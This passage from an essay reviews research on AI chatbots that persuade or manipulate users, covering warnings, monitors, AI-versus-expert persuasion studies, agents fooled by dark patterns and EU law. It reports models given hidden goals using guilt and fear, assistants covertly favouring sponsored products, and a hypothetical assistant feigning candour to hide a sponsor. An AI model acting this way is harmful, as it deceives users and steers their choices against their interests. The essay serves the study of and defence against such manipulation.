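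The messages also differed in scope. Orchinik and Rand warned that a model might present information selectively, a warning that applies to everything it writes, while the bookshop's label covered only the sponsored book. This explanation is plausible but untested, and showing the political warning to shoppers would be enough to test it.

Or people may accept advertising as normal but see political manipulation as an attack. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who had read the chatbot's instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Shoppers see "Sponsored" labels every day, and may be no more offended by an assistant that favours certain products than by a shop's window display. This is also a guess, since the bookshop experiment had no comparable measure.

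Warned people may also have been as persuaded as others but understated it in their ratings, something customers choosing a book could not do. This would be a demand effect, in which participants work out what an experiment is about and answer accordingly. DISARM is especially open to this problem because it kept pointing out the manipulation.

Several results suggest that demand effects are not the only explanation. The people warned about flattery could also have guessed what the researchers wanted, yet they still felt about as right as everyone else. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's bodily signals. Participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning about this, but there was no matching drop in how much their attitudes changed. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness might explain the lower ratings. In both studies,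 people changed their opinion of the chatbot without claiming to have resisted it. The dog's alerts changed choices between hotels, although those choices had no consequences and participants could have been trying to please the researchers here too.

Orchinik and Rand included a decision with a real incentive, in which participants chose which of two housing organisations should receive $100. But their main measure averaged this choice with four opinion questions, so the result doesn't show whether the warning affected the donation. A later survey that seemed unrelated to the experiment would be another good check, because people would have less reason to defend their earlier answers.

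### Whether warned people still take good advice

A warning that halves the influence of every chatbot could do more harm than good. Suppose a person has ten conversations with chatbots. One is manipulative and would move them 10 points in the wrong direction, while the other nine are honest and would each move them 2 points in the right direction. Halving every effect prevents 5 points of harm but removes 9 points of benefit.

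Orchinik and Rand's warnings evidently didn't turn people against AI. They lowered general trust in generative AI by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could be chance, and the data make a fall of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. But a person can trust AI as much as before and still give less weight to a sound argument from the chatbot they are using. The political questions also had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the people who changed their views least didn't necessarily judge best. Orchinik and Rand recommend testing whether warnings interfere with persuasion that helps people.

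In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the game reduced the success of both the chatbot collecting for charity and the chatbot that had no cause. The researchers acknowledge this as a possible limitation but see signs of discernment in other results. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity than those who had watched the video ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). These averages are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who refused.

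Players also rated the hotel assistant as more truthful than video watchers did. Fan and colleagues treat this as encouraging because they classed the assistant as ethical. But the assistant was promoting particular hotels, and their own analysis found that it often used biased information and claims of scarcity. People who found it more truthful after a lesson on persuasion may have been judging it less well.

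Discernment is much easier to measure when questions have right and wrong answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave pupils in their last years of school maths puzzles along with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some pupils had first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. Pupils adopted wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading the text didn't significantly reduce this. According to a summary on the University of Warwick's website, pupils who read the text ignored more of the correct suggestions.

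Telling people to be sceptical may not help either. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an article from the German research centre TRR 318, describes experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI that gradually got worse. Calling for scepticism didn't improve people's performance and tended to lower it. Neither of these experiments involved an AI that was trying to persuade anyone, so people had no hidden motive to detect. But they show that a warning can make people reject advice without helping them choose which advice to reject.

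Other lessons have had more selective effects. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*). Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems but barely changed their willingness to ask about lower-risk ones. This is the desired pattern, but it concerns when people intend to use an assistant, not how well they judge its answers. People may find it easier to apply a lesson about when to ask than one about which answers to believe.

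### Seeing the warning again

Almost all of this evidence comes from single-session studies, in which people read a warning or played a game, met a persuader and answered questions soon afterwards. The protection probably fades, as it does after other lessons about manipulation. People don't have to remember an alert, but they do have to keep paying attention to it. Research on computer security has found that people gradually stop noticing repeated warnings, though changing a warning's appearance slows this.

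Before their main experiment, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of DISARM. Some thought that repeated warnings would become a burden, and hardly anyone used a panel that listed every tactic. The researchers replaced the panel with a summary that people could choose to open, and kept only one notice that interrupted the conversation.

False alarms would make people tire of alerts sooner. In the group that could dismiss the dog's alerts, the software caught about 87% of the scripted manipulations and also barked at about 23% of the other replies. Because 10 of the 28 replies had a manipulative script, roughly two alerts in three were correct. Now suppose that a real assistant manipulates its user in only one reply out of 100. The share of correct alerts would be

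(0.01 × 0.87) / (0.01 × 0.87 + 0.99 × 0.23) ≈ 0.04,

or about one in 27. Most users would soon learn to ignore the dog, and they would be right about nearly every bark.

A school or a browser could provide a general warning like Orchinik and Rand's, because it doesn't depend on software that can spot manipulation or on a company that is honest about its chatbot's instructions. But the school or browser couldn't know which conversations are manipulative, so it would have to show the warning before honest ones too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even their more specific disclosure may lose some of its effect as people get used to it. To find out how quickly this happens, researchers would need to follow people through weeks of ordinary conversations, only a few of them with a chatbot that is selling something.

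## What changes when AI systems persuade better and act for people

Even if a warning halves a chatbot's influence, the remaining half grows as chatbots become more persuasive. How much this matters depends on how persuasive chatbots already are and what would make them more so.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the University of Oxford. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the subjects, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to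 £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift (points, compared with a non-political chat) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

Debaters still lost to the AI after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers restricted it to the debaters' pace, which also reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

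The AI was also better at persuading people to give away real money. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Voters have also changed their views after talking to chatbots that argued for a candidate. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes tests of this by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues before recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots moved people who opposed the candidate more than those who already supported the candidate. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but this didn't stop the effect. There was apparently no comparison group that didn't know, so we can't tell how much the knowledge helped.

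Chatbots also persuade people better than the usual campaign tools. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most, so part of the difference may come from the time people spent on the subject.

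Google DeepMind has tested manipulation as well as persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read cards that favoured one option. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In some of these conversations, it also had instructions to use tactics such as guilt and fear.

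In the policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but neither was clearly more effective than the other. In the health task, the version given only the goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a view that people already leaned towards. A model's persuasiveness therefore depends on the subject, and counting its manipulative tactics is a poor way to estimate its influence.

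All of these results come from people who had agreed to take part in a study. In the Oxford experiments, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend discussing tax policy with an unfamiliar chatbot. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found limited evidence of malicious actors using AI to manipulate people. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite later reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold two-way conversations with voters.

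### What makes a model more persuasive

An earlier and larger study from the same institute, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), shows what makes a model more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
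| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, affected persuasiveness more than model size did, so persuasive AI is not limited to rich companies. Adding software that picked the best draft made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

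Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear AI will do, added less than a point to persuasion, whichever method the researchers used. Giving facts, or what looked like facts, worked better. The more checkable claims a model made, the more it tended to persuade, and the less accurate the claims tended to be. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

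The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that telling GPT-4.1 to use facts made it considerably less persuasive, so that advice doesn't work for every model either.

People do not filter out the errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes still has to work out which of 37 claims are false, and people can't do this during a conversation.

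### If persuasion doubles

Orchinik and Rand estimated that their warnings removed either 48.1% of the attitude change or 2.06 points of it, depending on how they averaged the results. These two estimates lead to very different predictions for a stronger persuader. Unwarned people in their experiments moved 8.42 points on average. If a future model moved people exactly twice as far, which is an illustration and not a forecast, the average would be 16.84 points.

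| | Shift now | Shift if persuasion doubles |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8.42 | 16.84 |
| Warning that removes 48.1% | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Warning that removes 2.06 points | 6.4 | 14.8 |

If the warning removes a constant share, a warned person would end up moving slightly further than an unwarned person does today. If it removes a constant number of points, it would hardly matter. (The drift towards milder answers, which is part of the 8.42 points, wouldn't double, so real figures would be messier.)

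Researchers could test whether a warning removes a fixed share of an AI's persuasive effect or a fixed number of points by varying both the warning and the AI's strength in one experiment. They could weaken the same model by restricting it to human speed and length, which has already cut the AI's effect from 13.9 points to about 9.7. If the warning removes 48.1% of the effect, it should reduce the unrestricted model's effect by about 6.7 points and the restricted model's by about 4.7. If it removes a fixed number of points, the reduction should be the same for both.

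The researchers would therefore be looking for a difference of about two points. If ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points (a guess) after allowing for people's earlier opinions, they would need roughly 12,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a large experiment, but the 2025 study had six times as many participants.

The existing data suggest that a warning removes a constant share of the persuasive effect. Unwarned people changed their views much more on some topics than on others, but the percentage removed by the warning didn't detectably vary between topics. However, a stronger model might also be better at answering the doubts that a warning raises, and then the warning would remove a smaller share than it does now.

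### Arguments that fit the user's theory

People's beliefs about a model affect how much it can persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which people who held a misconception about economics discussed it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the consensus view of academic economists without inventing evidence. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Their suspicion made them harder to influence, which in this case helped them keep a mistaken belief.

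A model could also adapt to such beliefs to win a person's trust. Suppose a traveller tells a hotel site's assistant that it is only predicting words. The assistant could agree and add that it has no stake in which hotel they choose. Though true of the model, this would mislead the traveller if the site had instructed the assistant to favour a partner's hotel. If the traveller worried about hidden advertising, the assistant could mention a small fault in the partner's hotel to seem candid.

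In tests, personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive, which is a reason not to exaggerate this risk. But the models had information about people's opinions, age and politics, not their beliefs about AI. Removing someone's reason for distrusting the speaker may persuade them more than choosing an argument that suits them.

### Months of conversation

The influence of a single conversation mostly fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But many people talk to the same assistant every day, and each conversation can renew the effect of earlier ones.

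Suppose that a monthly conversation adds 10 points and that 40% of any effect survives each month, which is close to what the 2025 study found one month after a conversation. Just after each conversation, the total would approach

10 + 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … ≈ 16.7 points.

This estimate assumes that people never tire of the subject and can always be persuaded further, so the true figure could be lower. It could also be higher. An effect that kept shrinking by 60% a month would vanish within a year, but a little of the effect in the 2026 study remained.

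Long use also gives an assistant more chances to learn what its user believes and fears. Over time the user is more likely to notice bad advice, but mostly on practical matters, such as a recommended hotel that turns out to be noisy. A slow shift in the user's opinions is as hard to notice with an assistant as with a feed.

People may also come to depend on the assistant emotionally. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional and relational harms among both adults and minors, mostly in people who had turned to chatbots for intimacy or mental health support. The report describes these harms as correlated with chatbots, so it is unclear how many the chatbots caused. A warning read on the first day is unlikely to have much effect on someone who has felt understood by the assistant for a year.

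### When an agent does the choosing

People already rely a good deal on chatbots' judgement. *AI Watchdog* cites a national trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. When an AI agent acts for people, they lose the chance to decide not to follow its advice.

Suppose Tom asks an AI agent to book a hotel in Lisbon. A booking site displays a warning that only two rooms are left and has already ticked a box for insurance. Tom may know both tricks well, but his knowledge can't help him because he never sees the page. Whether the tricks work depends on how the agent's model responds to them.

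*AI Watchdog* cites research in which agents built on language models followed dark patterns on test websites. Delegating a task to an agent can therefore move the weakness from the person to the agent instead of removing it. Delegating also creates a new weakness, because the company that supplies the agent may earn commission from a hotel the agent books.

An agent can do shopping tasks that bore people, such as reading every line of the terms or comparing 50 hotels. Researchers can run it through the same page a thousand times, with and without a manipulative trick, and measure how often the trick works. They could also test people on the same pages. Delegation would protect people wherever the tricks work less often on the agent than on them.

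Sellers can run the same tests. Because people differ, a trick might work on only a third of human customers. But if millions of customers use the same model, a seller can keep adjusting a page in private until it fools the model, and that page can then work on nearly all of them.

### Protections that don't need an attentive user

A monitoring tool can check a conversation for manipulation on the user's behalf. In *AI Watchdog*, a barking dog served as the warning and reduced how often people followed a chatbot's steering, although 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Anyone can download the model that triggers the dog, so the monitor could eventually run on the user's own computer, where a company that profits from steering would not control it or see what it found.

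A warning only helps if someone notices it. A monitor for agents could instead block a purchase or send the agent back to untick a box. But the software looks for tactics such as flattery and brand favouritism, while the most persuasive models rely on making a large number of claims. To catch those, a monitor would have to check facts and detect what the chatbot had left out. Monitors also make mistakes, and *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which faulty ones steered people away from accurate information.

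Regulators could also restrict the steering itself. In the bookshop experiment, customers chose sponsored books about half as often when the assistant only listed them first as when it actively promoted them and labelled them as sponsored. A rule that let sponsors pay for a higher place in the list, but not for a more favourable description, would probably reduce steering far more than a label would. A regulator could enforce it without asking customers what they noticed, by repeating the same request with a different product sponsored each time and checking whether the descriptions change.

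AI developers set some limits of their own. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks in its models. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, so it excludes most cases where an assistant steers a user to an overpriced hotel.

These limits differ between companies. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request. Models rarely refused on ordinary politics, and every model in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues argued as instructed. Anyone can also avoid a company's limits by training a small open model to persuade.

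### What EU law requires

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT creates, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which only some of its users use.

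The Act also prohibits deceptive and manipulative design, but only on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Designating ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't by itself bring it under this ban. The ban also doesn't cover practices that fall under the EU's older consumer and data protection laws.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", as Akbulut and colleagues explain. An assistant that persuades a million people to overpay by €10 each costs them €10 million in total, but no single customer loses much. The experiments with AI labels suggest that the Act's separate duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI would not help these customers either.

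On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close part of this gap. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would forbid every trader with an online interface, not only platforms, from running it in a way likely to manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover and add new tricks to a blacklist without a new law. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions on it, and companies would then have 12 months to adapt.

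It isn't obvious how the proposal would treat AI agents. A page that fools Tom's agent doesn't deceive Tom, who never saw it. But it does distort what he buys, and the proposal also covers designs that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the questions that still need careful study.

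### Why literacy is still worth having

Laws and monitors leave gaps that a warning can partly fill. A warning costs almost nothing, and it works against models that no regulator has examined, including those someone trained on a laptop to persuade people. It can also add to other protections. If a rule removed 60% of an assistant's influence and a warning then halved the rest, 20% would remain (the 60% is invented).

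Rules also depend on people understanding why they exist. Regulators learn about many abuses from complaints, and someone who has never considered that a shop can instruct its AI assistant won't know there is anything to complain about.

The lessons should probably change. Teaching people to judge each claim as they read it looks hopeless when a chatbot makes 37 claims in 15 minutes. It may be more useful to teach people to ask who is paying for the assistant, and to put important questions to a second assistant run by a different company.

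People who use agents need to decide what to delegate. A hotel booking with free cancellation is safer to delegate than a pension. Tom could also set a price limit and ask to see the three cheapest hotels the agent rejected, then look one of them up himself. He can do all of this without knowing how the model works.
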